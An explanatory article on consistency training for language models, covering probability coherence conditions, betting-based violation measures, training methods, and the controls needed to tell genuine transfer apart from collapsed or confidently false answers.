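# Whether training a model to be consistent on some logical relations makes it consistent on others

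## What consistency training is and why its reach matters

Consistency training rewards a language model for giving answers that fit together across related questions. Developers usually score each answer separately, regardless of how the model answers other questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace several familiar faults to this practice, such as a model's answer shifting with the opinion the user has just expressed. Each reply can look sound on its own, and the fault shows only when someone compares two replies. Consistency training therefore scores groups of answers together. How far its effect spreads beyond the groups used in training is an open question.

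### Two answers about one bridge

Much of the research works with probabilities, because they show how much two answers disagree as well as whether they do. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, get probabilities from a model in two ways. The first is to ask a yes-or-no question, read off the probabilities the model gives "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply, and rescale them to sum to one. If "yes" gets 0.56, "no" gets 0.24 and other words share the rest, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.7. The second is to ask the model to write down a number. The two methods can give different probabilities for the same question, and Li and colleagues point out that a language model has no single probability for an answer.

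The numbers a model writes also change from run to run, because models normally pick their words partly at random. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* by asking five times and averaging the answers. "Stated probability" covers all these readings.

Suppose someone asks a model for the probability that a bridge under construction will open before 2030, and the model answers 0.7. In a fresh conversation, someone asks for the probability that the bridge will not open before 2030, and the model answers 0.5. Nobody can check either answer against the outcome yet, but exactly one of the two things will happen, so the probabilities have to sum to 1. These sum to 1.2, and the excess of 0.2 is the simplest measure of the violation.

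A conflict like this has practical consequences. A road planner who orders signs once the chance of an opening passes 0.6 would order them after asking the first question, but after asking the other would infer a chance of 0.5 and wait. Li and colleagues worry that the wording of a question can decide what an automated system does when it acts on a model's probabilities.

Consistency is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. A model that gave a probability of 0.1 to the bridge opening and 0.9 to it not opening would be consistent even if the bridge were due to open next week. Consistency also differs from calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated on questions of the form "Will it happen?" and still give answers to "Will it not happen?" that contradict those forecasts.

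### The relations and their conditions

A logical relation between claims restricts which of them can be true together. Each relation constrains the stated probabilities, where p(A) is the stated probability of claim A.

| Relation | Everyday example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A: "The shop is open." Not A: "The shop is not open." | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 |
| Equivalence | A: "Today is Tuesday." B: "Yesterday was Monday." | p(A) = p(B) |
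| Implication | A: "Rex is a poodle." B: "Rex is a dog." | p(A) ≤ p(B) |
| Conjunction | A: "It will rain." B: "The train will be late." A and B: "It will rain and the train will be late." | p(A and B) is at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 |
| Symmetry | A: "Anna is married to Ben." B: "Ben is married to Anna." | p(A) = p(B) |
| Transitivity | A: "Anna is taller than Ben." B: "Ben is taller than Carla." C: "Anna is taller than Carla." | p(C) ≥ p(A) + p(B) − 1 |

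*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten conditions for testing models that predict events, including the conditions for negation, equivalence, implication and conjunction. Of these four, only the lower limit for conjunction needs explaining. If rain has probability 0.8 and a late train 0.6, then it doesn't rain in 20% of cases and the train is on time in 40%. At most 60% of cases can therefore lack rain or a late train, so at least 40% must have both.

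Unlike the other relations, symmetry and transitivity cannot be recognized from the form of a sentence. They depend on what the words mean, so "married to" is symmetric and "taller than" is transitive, but "is the parent of" is neither. Given the meaning, the conditions follow from the other rows. Symmetry makes "Anna is married to Ben" equivalent to "Ben is married to Anna". Transitivity means that "Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla" implies "Anna is taller than Carla", so the last claim must be at least as probable as the conjunction, which has the lower limit just worked out. If a model gives the first two comparisons probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it must give the third at least 0.7.

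A set of stated probabilities is coherent when all of them fit one probability distribution over the possible situations. A consistency check is a set of related questions that tests one relation, so passing it is only a small part of being coherent. When the relation is an inequality, the simple violation is the amount by which the answers overshoot the limit, or zero if they stay within it. Random variation in the answers also causes some violation. Li and colleagues asked one of the systems they tested the same questions twice to estimate how large a gap this variation alone would produce.

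### What a betting opponent would gain

An old argument for why probabilities should cohere uses bets. If the model must bet at the probabilities it gives, an opponent can sell it one ticket for 70 cents that pays one dollar if the bridge opens in time, and another for 50 cents that pays one dollar if it does not. The opponent collects $1.20 and pays out exactly one dollar whatever happens, so the opponent is certain to gain 20 cents, which equals the simple violation.

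A bookmaker who never changed its prices would keep losing the 20 cents without limit, so its total loss can't serve as a measure. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the opponent trades. An opponent who moves the price of a claim from a to b earns log(b/a) if the claim is true and log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it is false, with natural logarithms and the scale of the market set at one dollar. The violation is the largest profit the opponent can guarantee whatever happens.

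For the bridge, the opponent moves the price of "it opens" from 0.7 to some value p, and the price of "it does not open" from 0.5 to 1 − p. If the bridge opens, the two trades together earn log(p/0.7) + log(p/0.5). If it does not, they earn log((1 − p)/0.3) + log((1 − p)/0.5). Raising p improves the first sum and worsens the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where the two are equal, at p ≈ 0.604. The profit there is

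−2 log(√(0.7 × 0.5) + √(0.3 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.043,

or a little over 4 cents. If the bridge opens, the opponent loses 14.7 cents on the first price and gains 19.0 on the second; if it does not, the opponent gains 27.7 cents and loses 23.4. As a by-product the calculation yields repaired probabilities, 0.604 and 0.396, which do sum to one.

Measuring violations through a market puts different relations into one unit, so a researcher can add them up. It also gives more weight to errors near certainty. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation miss a sum of one by 0.1, as do 0.89 and 0.01, but the betting measure is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. This seems right, since a stated 0.01 is a far stronger commitment than a stated 0.5. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the measure is 0.01 or higher, and the bridge answers score about four times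 that.

### Four ways to push violations down

The most direct method adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training drives down. Pres and colleagues write the combined objective as the ordinary one plus a consistency term multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. For the bridge, the extra term could be the excess of 0.2, or its square, and each training step would shift the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to bring the sum of the two answers closer to one. The ordinary term is still needed because a model that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies negation perfectly. The penalty also doesn't show which answer is wrong, since it disappears whether the answers become 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.5.

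Such a penalty works only if the violation varies smoothly with the model's weights. Probabilities read off the first word vary this way, but written replies do not, so developers can use reinforcement learning for those. The model writes several answers, a checker scores how well they agree, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, apply this to a model that judges whether a conversation breaks a set of rules. A conversation that breaks one rule breaks the set, so the model's verdict on the set should agree with its verdicts on the individual rules. They train the verdict on the set to follow the individual verdicts, and remark that the opposite direction would have been equally valid. *Self-CTRL* (2026) allows changes in either direction. Its reward rises when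 a model's description of its own behaviour predicts what the model does. If a model says it refuses some request and then complies, training may change the behaviour or the description.

A developer can also repair the answers first and then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to imitate the repaired versions. For the bridge, the new examples would give 0.604 to the claim and 0.396 to its negation. Pres and colleagues describe a cruder variant, common in practice, in which the developer discards the answers that clash and trains on the rest. Yamin and colleagues correct the model's actions to fit its beliefs. In one of their cases, a student may drop out, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worth giving once the probability of dropping out reaches 100/1,100, about 0.09. The training example keeps the probability the model gave when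 shown only the evidence and pairs it with the action that this probability and the costs imply, without using the true outcome.

A system can also correct inconsistencies after the model answers. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores a model's yes-or-no answers in an external memory, together with rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". It assigns a penalty for breaking each rule and for overturning each answer, with larger penalties for answers the model is more confident in. Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that a poodle is a dog and 0.3 confident that a poodle has no tail, and the penalty for breaking the rule is 0.8. A solver looks for the smallest total penalty, so it overturns the answer about the tail. The system can also place earlier answers before a new question as reminders. Paleka and colleagues built a similar wrapper for forecasts, which asks the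 model related questions, adjusts its probabilities to make them more consistent, and returns the adjusted probabilities. Neither system changes the model's weights, so without the wrapper the model gives its original inconsistent answers.

### From checking models to the question of reach

Interest in consistency among people concerned with AI oversight goes back to Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to find mistakes in models whose answers people cannot grade, either because the model is better than they are or because the answer lies in the future. No human can say whether a leading chess engine has valued a position correctly, but rotating a board without pawns or castling rights by 90 degrees should not change the value. Similarly, nobody in 2023 could check a forecast of the 2026 World Cup, but a model that gives Argentina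 a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. When a model breaks such a rule, at least one of its answers must be wrong, though the check cannot show which. Fluri and colleagues place the method within scalable oversight, the effort to supervise models when the right answer is hard or impossible to obtain. A LessWrong post about the work, *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, urged researchers to start before broadly superhuman models exist, because superhuman models will appear in different fields at unpredictable times.

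Once a consistency check exists, a developer can train a model on it, but no training set will list all the ways in which claims about medicine, law or engineering are related. A thousand claims form 499,500 pairs, and the claims in any pair may be related. Twenty claims allow more than a million conjunctions. Most relations also depend on the subject matter, so someone has to know that poodles are dogs before anyone can test whether a model's answers are consistent with that fact. Kassner and colleagues collected 2,612 rules for a test confined to animals and plants, and those rules cover only implications and exclusions such as "a bird is not a fish".

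Training covers only a sample of cases, so its value depends on how the model behaves outside that sample. If a model trained on negation also becomes more consistent about implication and conjunction, and about subjects absent from the training data, a modest set of checks could improve much of its behaviour. Pres and colleagues hope for something like this, by analogy with instruction tuning, in which training on a limited set of instructions produces a model that follows instructions in general. But a model might equally learn that the probabilities it gives to an event happening and not happening should add up to one, and still give a higher probability to an animal being a poodle than to its being a dog.

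## What counts as transfer to an untrained relation

If violations fall on an untrained relation, two other explanations have to be ruled out before concluding that the model has become more coherent in general. The untrained relation may follow from the trained ones by arithmetic, which makes improvement almost certain. Or the model may have stopped giving informative answers, and uninformative answers rarely conflict.

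### Derived and independent relations

Suppose a developer trains a model on negation and implication and succeeds completely. Let A be "Rex is a poodle" and B be "Rex is a dog". The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A": if Rex is not a dog, he is not a poodle. Nobody trained the model on this, but

p(not B) = 1 − p(B) ≤ 1 − p(A) = p(not A).

The two equalities are negation conditions, and the inequality between them is the implication condition. The contrapositive is therefore a derived relation, meaning one that must hold if the trained relations hold exactly.

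Consistency on negation does not guarantee consistency on implication. A model could give 0.9 to "Rex is a poodle" and 0.1 to its negation, and 0.3 to "Rex is a dog" and 0.7 to its negation. Both pairs sum to 1, as negation requires, but the model violates implication because it gives the poodle claim 0.6 more than the dog claim. Consistency on implication does not guarantee consistency on negation either. A model that gives 0.8 to every claim never violates an implication, but its probabilities for each claim and its negation sum to 1.6 rather than 1.

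A model can likewise satisfy symmetry while violating transitivity. The relation "was born in the same year as" is both symmetric and transitive. A model might assign a probability of 0.9 to Anna and Ben sharing a birth year, 0.9 to Ben and Carla, and 0.2 to Anna and Carla, regardless of which name comes first. These probabilities are perfectly symmetric, but transitivity requires at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 for Anna and Carla, so the violation is 0.6.

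Whether a relation counts as derived depends on what else the developer trained. If the developer trained implication but not negation, consistency on the contrapositive doesn't follow. A model could assign a probability of 0.3 to "Rex is a poodle" and 0.5 to "Rex is a dog", which satisfies implication, but assign 0.9 to "Rex is not a dog" and 0.2 to "Rex is not a poodle", which violates the contrapositive.

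Some derivations are easy to miss. COND, one of the ten conditions that Paleka and colleagues use, requires, for example, that the probability of rain times the probability of a late train given rain equal the probability of both. Another, CONDCOND, extends the product to three events, say rain, a late train and a missed meeting. It follows from applying COND first to rain and the late train, then to "rain and a late train" and the missed meeting. A researcher who trained on COND and reported success on CONDCOND would have found little more than COND applied twice. The limits on the probability of "A or B" also follow from the conditions for negation, conjunction and equivalence, since "it will rain or the train will be late" is false exactly when it doesn't rain and the train is on time.

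In practice, training leaves some error, and errors in the trained relations can add up in a relation derived from them. If no negation or implication violation exceeds 0.05, the contrapositive can still be off by up to 0.15, because its derivation uses negation twice and implication once. Longer derivations can accumulate more error. The derivation also works only if the trained relations hold for every claim it uses, including awkwardly worded ones.

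Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, show that a model can be much more consistent on some logical relations than on others. They wrote 350 questions and four reworded versions of each. One question states the rule that rain means wet ground, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version restates the rule as "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", so the correct answer is still yes. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the contrapositive version correctly in 72.4% of cases. The figure was 94.6% for versions that ask the opposite question ("Is the ground not wet?") and 98.7% for versions that change the wording but not the logic. With the model's reasoning setting on high, the contrapositive figure reached 94.5%.

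Gu and Chen's result does not measure transfer, because they did no consistency training and their questions supply the rule that the model has to apply. It does show that a model can handle simple negation well and still make mistakes when it has to combine negation with a conditional, so improvement on a derived relation is a real achievement. But a model would improve on the contrapositive whether it had gained a general disposition towards coherence or had only learned negation and implication thoroughly. Independent relations are therefore a better test of which explanation of consistency training is right.

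### From pairs to larger sets

Suppose three candidates compete for one seat, and a model gives each a 0.5 chance of winning and a 0.5 chance of losing. These probabilities pass the negation checks, because each candidate's two chances sum to 1. They also pass the pairwise checks, which require any two candidates' chances of winning to sum to at most 1, since only one can win. But all three chances of winning sum to 1.5, when they should also sum to at most 1. Someone could sell the model a ticket on each candidate for 50 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins, collecting $1.50 and paying out at most $1. Selling only two of the tickets wouldn't guarantee a profit, because the seller would collect $1 and might have to pay out $1.

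Real forecasts contain the same fault. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation (roughly a typical daily move), 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to the range that covers both. Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three together are not, because the probabilities of the two smaller ranges sum to 0.7833 instead of 0.8167.

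Checking triples as well does not solve the problem. If four candidates each have a probability of one third, any three sum to 1 and pass the check, but all four sum to 1.33. The same problem arises for any fixed size k, because k + 1 candidates at 1/k each pass every check on k candidates but together sum to more than 1.

Reconciling answers pair by pair can also leave them inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question in three wordings, with answers of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A wrapper that reconciles each wording's answer with the next returns about 0.55 for the first wording and 0.65 for the second, which still disagree.

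*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) turns these observations into a hierarchy. At level k, the betting opponent may combine bets on at most k related claims. Negation and equivalence belong to level 2, and conjunction and transitivity to level 3. The violation at each level is the largest profit that the opponent can guarantee per one-dollar ticket traded. For the three candidates, it is zero at level 2 and about 0.167 at level 3, where the opponent makes 50 cents on three tickets. This is also the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, since every candidate has to move from 0.5 to 0.333.

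The violation never falls from one level to the next, because an opponent who may use three tickets can still use only two. At the highest level, the opponent may bet on all the claims at once. A theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 shows that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if such an opponent has no guaranteed profit.

Checking a fixed level is feasible. A hundred claims form 161,700 triples, and each triple allows at most eight combinations of true and false. All hundred claims together allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. In many cases there are methods that avoid listing them all, but checking full coherence is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast method. For example, if a model gives probability 1 to each requirement for a school timetable, its answers are coherent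 exactly when some timetable meets all the requirements. A method that always checked coherence quickly would therefore always determine quickly whether such a timetable exists.

The difficulty matters less when the questions distinguish only a few possible situations. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a single calculation over those situations then checks everything that coherence requires of the answers. If it finds no guaranteed profit, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. The calculation gets larger as the number of situations grows. The stock forecasts use four ranges for each day's return, so four days give 256 situations, which is still an easy calculation. A researcher can therefore measure transfer by full coherence on a small set of questions instead of by a list of separate relations, though the result applies only to those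 questions.

Adding questions to a set can raise the measured violation but never lower it, so a larger set may score higher just because of its size. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely their logic linked them. The closely linked sets showed more violation, by an average of 0.00097 when the questions joined two stocks and 0.0021 when they joined two days. These differences are substantial, since the same model averaged about 0.0021 on their basic one-day test.

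Dragonevskiy predicts from the hierarchy that a model trained on sets of up to k claims will become more coherent on new cases of the same size, but not on cases with k + 1 claims. The mathematics implies only that success at level k does not guarantee success at level k + 1. A model may still learn more than its training requires, and the hierarchy does not guarantee success on new cases of size k either. The prediction is therefore a conjecture about learning, close to the view that models pick up only the patterns in their training. Dragonevskiy's own experiments, which have not been peer reviewed, supported it for conjunction but not for transitivity.

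A check on three claims is also not always independent of the checks on their pairs. For the claims that Rex is a poodle, a dog and an animal, passing the pair checks guarantees that all three probabilities are consistent, because any probabilities that rise from the narrowest claim to the broadest fit some distribution. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 fit a 20% chance of a poodle, 30% of another dog, 40% of another animal and 10% of something else. A fair test of Dragonevskiy's prediction needs sets like the three candidates, which can fail even though every pair passes.

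### Empty answers and false worlds

A model that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies a surprising number of conditions besides negation. The table shows whether that answer satisfies each of the ten conditions Paleka and colleagues use.

| Check | Condition | With 0.5 everywhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
| PARAPHRASE (equivalence) | p(A) = p(B) | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
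| CONSEQUENCE (implication) | p(A) ≤ p(B) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| ANDOR | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 1 = 1 | Pass |
| AND | p(A) + p(B) − 1 ≤ p(A and B) ≤ the smaller of p(A) and p(B) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| OR | the larger of p(A) and p(B) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ p(A) + p(B) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
| BUT | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) | 0.5 against 1 | Fail |
| COND | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.25 against 0.5 | Fail |
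| CONDCOND | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 0.125 against 0.5 | Fail |
| EXPEVIDENCE | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | Pass |

A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues mention three of the seven: PARAPHRASE, EXPEVIDENCE and NEGATION. The model fails the remaining checks by a wide margin, scoring about 0.17 on BUT, 0.07 on COND and 0.19 on CONDCOND on their betting measure, where 0.01 already counts as a failure. Dragonevskiy describes answering 0.5 to everything as coherent, which is correct only if the questions involve just simple claims and their negations.

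Each of the seven checks passes separately, but no single distribution has all the probabilities used to pass them. If A, B and "A and B" all have probability 0.5, then A and B must always occur together. But if A has probability 0.5 given B and also 0.5 given not B, as in the EXPEVIDENCE row, then B makes no difference to A.

Suppose a developer trains a model on negation, tests it on implication, conjunction and disjunction, and finds almost no violations. These results don't establish transfer, even though the three untrained relations are independent of negation, because a model that had collapsed to answering 0.5 to every question would produce the same results. Adding BUT or COND to the test would detect this collapse.

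A partial collapse is harder to notice. If every answer moved halfway towards 0.5, the model that gave 0.9 to Rex being a poodle and 0.3 to his being a dog would now give 0.7 and 0.4. The implication violation would drop from 0.6 to 0.3 because the model had become less sure of everything, without learning anything about dogs.

A model can also pass all ten checks by answering with certainty about one fixed world, even a false one. Suppose that in this world the Earth is flat and whales are fish, and the model gives probability 1 to every claim that is true there and 0 to every claim that is false. Negation holds because exactly one of a claim and its negation is true in that world. The rules for "and" and "or" hold because the model works out compound claims from their parts. In the conditional checks, any term whose condition is false is multiplied by zero, and where the condition is true,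 the model gives the conditional claim the same probability as the plain one.

Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and who stays coherent whatever they ask. Because the flat-Earth model is certain about one world, it is coherent at every level of the hierarchy with very little computation. This undercuts Dragonevskiy's inference, from the difficulty of verification, that any system with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level. Coherence is hard when a system must also keep sensible degrees of doubt about many connected questions.

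Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Some of Dragonevskiy's training runs ended with probabilities near 0.5 for every claim, and others with extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer matched the facts. In principle, *BeliefBank* and other systems that repair answers afterwards can also make answers consistent without making them correct. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026), which proposes a wrapper that reconciles a model's answers to a hypothesis and its negation, warns that a system can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong about the task.

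### Passing by chance

Some relations are also much easier to satisfy by chance than others. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) calculate how often each relation would hold if coin flips decided whether each claim was true or false. An implication fails only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false, so it holds three times in four. Transitivity fails only when both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so it holds seven times in eight. A claim and its negation get opposite values only half the time.

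Richardson and colleagues therefore measure how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance).

After this correction, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.8 for negation, 0.6 for implication and 0.2 for transitivity. Without it, a model that had learned nothing about transitivity could appear better at transitivity than at negation.

Richardson and colleagues also tested models that had received no consistency training, and the results show that scores can change for unrelated reasons. They took probabilities from the words a model would choose to continue a sentence, and counted how often the model did better than chance. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million weights, did so on 81.0% of the transitivity items and 79.7% of the implication items, compared with 40.4% and 45.2% for the version with 12 billion weights. On negation the two were almost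 level, at 18.5% and 19.2%. The small model more often gave the broader claim the higher probability, as implication requires. Richardson and colleagues caution against concluding that larger models reason worse. This matters for transfer because training that made a model favour broad claims could raise its implication score, whether or not the model treated one claim as following from the other.

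### What a transfer test has to control

This table uses invented numbers to show how the controls work. In the example, a developer adds a negation term to a model's training and then tests the model on implication. Rows W to Z are four possible results of this experiment.

| Run | Implication violation | Informativeness | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 0.08 | 0.50 | 78% |
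| Same training without the negation term | 0.15 | 0.55 | 85% |
| With the negation term, result W | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% |
| With the negation term, result X | 0.00 | 0.02 | 51% |
| With the negation term, result Y | 0.00 | 0.98 | 52% |
| With the negation term, result Z | 0.03 | 0.54 | 85% |

A run without the negation term is needed because any further training changes a model's answers. It has to be equally long and use the same data, so that the negation term is the only difference. The untouched base model is also needed because ordinary training can damage consistency, as it did in some of Dragonevskiy's experiments. In result W, the negation term only prevents this damage, and the model ends up no more consistent than it was at the start. A researcher who compared it only with the run without the negation term would report that violations had almost halved.

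If the training includes a truth anchor, a term that scores some answers against known facts, the comparison run must keep it and drop only the consistency term. Otherwise, the anchor's effect could be mistaken for the consistency term's. The anchor pushes the model's answers towards 1 for true claims and towards 0 for their negations, which brings the sum of the two closer to 1 even without a consistency term. When Dragonevskiy trained a model with the anchor but no consistency term, the median negation violation was 0.118, compared with 0.282 after training with neither.

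Informativeness exposes result X, where the model has collapsed to answers near 0.5. Dragonevskiy measures it as

1 − H(p)/H(0.5), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is greatest at 0.5. The score is 0 for an answer of 0.5, about 0.12 for 0.7, 0.53 for 0.9 and 1 for complete certainty. A model can score high without good reason. Before any consistency training, Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-weight model, scored close to 1 on almost every type of question, including questions about invented people and objects, where it had no basis for certainty. Its violations were near zero on most of the same tests, so some of its apparent coherence came from unfounded confidence. Another model, SmolLM3-3B, was much more confident about real things than invented ones, as it should be. Comparing the two kinds of question is an easy way to check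 whether a model's confidence reflects knowledge.

Result Y, a consistent false world, scores well on informativeness, so only accuracy on known facts reveals it. Those facts must be absent from the training data, or the model could repeat them while describing a false world everywhere else. Transfer would look like result Z, where violations fall below both comparison figures while informativeness and accuracy stay level with the run without the term. Several runs with different random starting points are also necessary, because Dragonevskiy's first experiment produced both healthy and collapsed models from the same settings, and an average over them would not have described either kind.

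Even result Z could be partly noise. The measure of implication violations counts overshoots but not undershoots, so random variation raises its average. Suppose a model's answers to two claims average 0.5 each and vary independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average answers satisfy the implication condition, but the mean measured violation is about 0.028. Training that only made the answers steadier would lower this figure without changing the average answers.

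To estimate the noise, Andrews and Sarkar put every question in their main test five times to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions, and rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of the mean violation of about 0.002, so most of the incoherence in that test was systematic. Paleka and colleagues suggest a rule for when repetition is too expensive. They check whether the observed gap would be surprising from a forecaster who estimates each probability from 400 simulated futures. Answers of 0.5 for a claim and 0.59 for its negation are just within the range they accept.

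The test items need as much care as the training runs. A model could learn to answer any question containing "it is not the case that" with one minus its answer to the rest of the sentence. This rule would work on every new fact in the same wording but would be useless for "Rex is anything but a poodle". Removing duplicates does not rule this out. Dragonevskiy removed every test claim that had appeared word for word in training, but most of the remaining claims still came from the same families of templates. A stricter test would use items written by other people, with different sentence patterns and subject matter.

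*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) describes a design that separates logical form from content. A model trains on 1,500 synthetic problems built from implication rules alone, and is then tested on ordinary problems and on four logically equivalent reformulations of them that were absent from training. Comparing the scores shows how much performance drops when only the form changes. Because the new forms are equivalent to the old ones, success would show that the model can handle the same logic in another form, but not that learning one relation had improved an independent one. To show that, a researcher would have to leave an independent relation out of training entirely and test it in wording the model had not seen.

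## The same relation on new facts, wordings and domains

The easiest kind of transfer keeps the trained relation and changes only the material. A model that has learned to give the same answer to two wordings of a geography question might also do so for medical questions, or for a style of rewording it wasn't trained on. Tests often change the subject and the presentation together, so a good average can hide a weakness in one of them. Yamin and colleagues changed them separately and found that, of the two things their models learned, one transferred better to new subjects and the other to new presentations.

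### Acting on a stated probability

The experiment concerns two conditions for a model that makes decisions. Its action must fit its stated probability, and that probability must not change just because something is at stake.

In the student-dropout case described earlier, unnecessary support is a false positive, with a cost cFP of 100, and a missed dropout is a false negative, with a cost cFN of 1,000. If p is the probability of dropping out, support has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100 and holding back has an expected cost of p × 1,000. The two are equal at

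p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN) = 100 / 1,100 ≈ 0.091.

At p = 0.2, offering support has an expected loss of 80 and holding back has an expected loss of 200, so the model should offer support. At p = 0.05, the expected losses are 95 and 50, so it should hold back. A model that states a probability of 0.2 and then holds back contradicts itself, whatever the student goes on to do.

Yamin and colleagues wrote 200 such cases from 20 public datasets, on subjects from loan defaults to faults in steel plates. They first asked each model for a probability without mentioning costs. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave the model the same description along with a decision, and asked for a probability and an action in one reply. They used five pairs of costs, which set the threshold at values from 0.091 to 0.909. The prompts did not include the threshold, so the model had to work it out from the costs.

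Those terms came in eight framings, which fall into four classes. At a threshold of 0.091 they look like this:

| Class | Framing | Terms on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Intervention | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 1,100 |
| Protective action | Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 for a payout of 1,100 |
| Hedge | Betting | Stake 100 to win 1,000 |
| Hedge | Trading | Pay 100 for a contract with a net profit of 1,000 |
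| Sure or uncertain payment | Contingency | Take a fee of 100, or 1,100 only if the event happens |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Holdout | Sell for 100 today, or wait for 1,100 that comes only if the event happens |
| Abstract ratio | Loss ratio | Wrongly holding back costs ten times as much as wrongly acting |
| Abstract ratio | Utility ratio | Rightly acting earns ten times as much as rightly holding back |

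The six models were small, with at most 12 billion weights, and came from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. Training used 15 of the 20 subjects. The other five (wildfires, gamma-ray signals, office occupancy, online purchases and heart disease) appeared only in the tests. Each training run also left out two framings. In half of the set-ups, these made up a whole class, such as bets and trades. In the other half, they came from different classes, and training included the other framing from each, so a model that never saw a bet in training did see a trade.

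Decision error is the share of actions that don't fit the probability the model gives in the same reply. Belief distortion is how far that probability is from the one the model gave before it knew the stakes. Because answers vary from run to run, Yamin and colleagues estimated the average shift that random variation alone would produce and removed it by subtracting squares. For example, if the average shift is 0.10 and random variation alone would produce 0.06, the distortion is √(0.10² − 0.06²) = 0.08.

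Before training, when the models gave only a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability beside them, and the stakes moved their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the noise. Training on short answers of this kind improved every model on both measures, even on new subjects and framings. How much of the benefit carried over depended on what was new:

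| | New subjects | New framings |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the action to the probability | Error within 0.03 of that on familiar subjects for five models, and lower for the sixth | Error higher for every model, and 0.16 to 0.43 when the whole class was new |
| Keeping the probability fixed | Distortion two to three times as large | Distortion larger by at most 0.02 |

One reason for the upper row may be that a model can get the familiar framings right with too narrow a rule. A model trained on insurance but never on bets or trades could divide the premium by the payout, which gives the right threshold for insurance (100/1,100 in the table). For a bet, the quoted figure is the net win instead of the full payout, so the same division gives 100/1,000, which is nearly right. But at a threshold of 0.5, insurance pays 200 for a premium of 100, while a bet wins 100 on a stake of 100. Dividing stake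 by win then gives 1, so the model would refuse a bet that it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. If it had also trained on trades, where the quoted figure is a net profit, it would have had to learn a better rule. This fits the finding that errors were lower when training included the missing framing's partner.

The lower row probably reflects what the model practised. Its training examples included probabilities for students, machines and borrowers, so it could learn roughly what number it tends to give for each kind of case, and that number stays the same whether the decision is a bet or an insurance policy. It had no such practice with gamma rays. This would explain why its beliefs hold steady when the framing changes but drift more on new subjects, though the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from others.

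### Short answers and written-out reasoning

Yamin and colleagues trained a second set of models to reason in writing before answering. The training text combined the model's own reasoning about the evidence with a calculation using the costs in that framing. These models were the most coherent overall. Three of the larger ones misapplied the costs on fewer than 2% of items in familiar framings, and the version that reasoned in writing made fewer errors than the short-answer version in all but one comparison.

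Written-out training transferred worse, though, when measured against what the models could do before training. Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B already erred on only 5% to 8% of decisions when prompted to reason step by step. On framings from a new class, Qwen 4B, Qwen 9B and one of the smaller Gemma models did worse after training than with that prompt alone.

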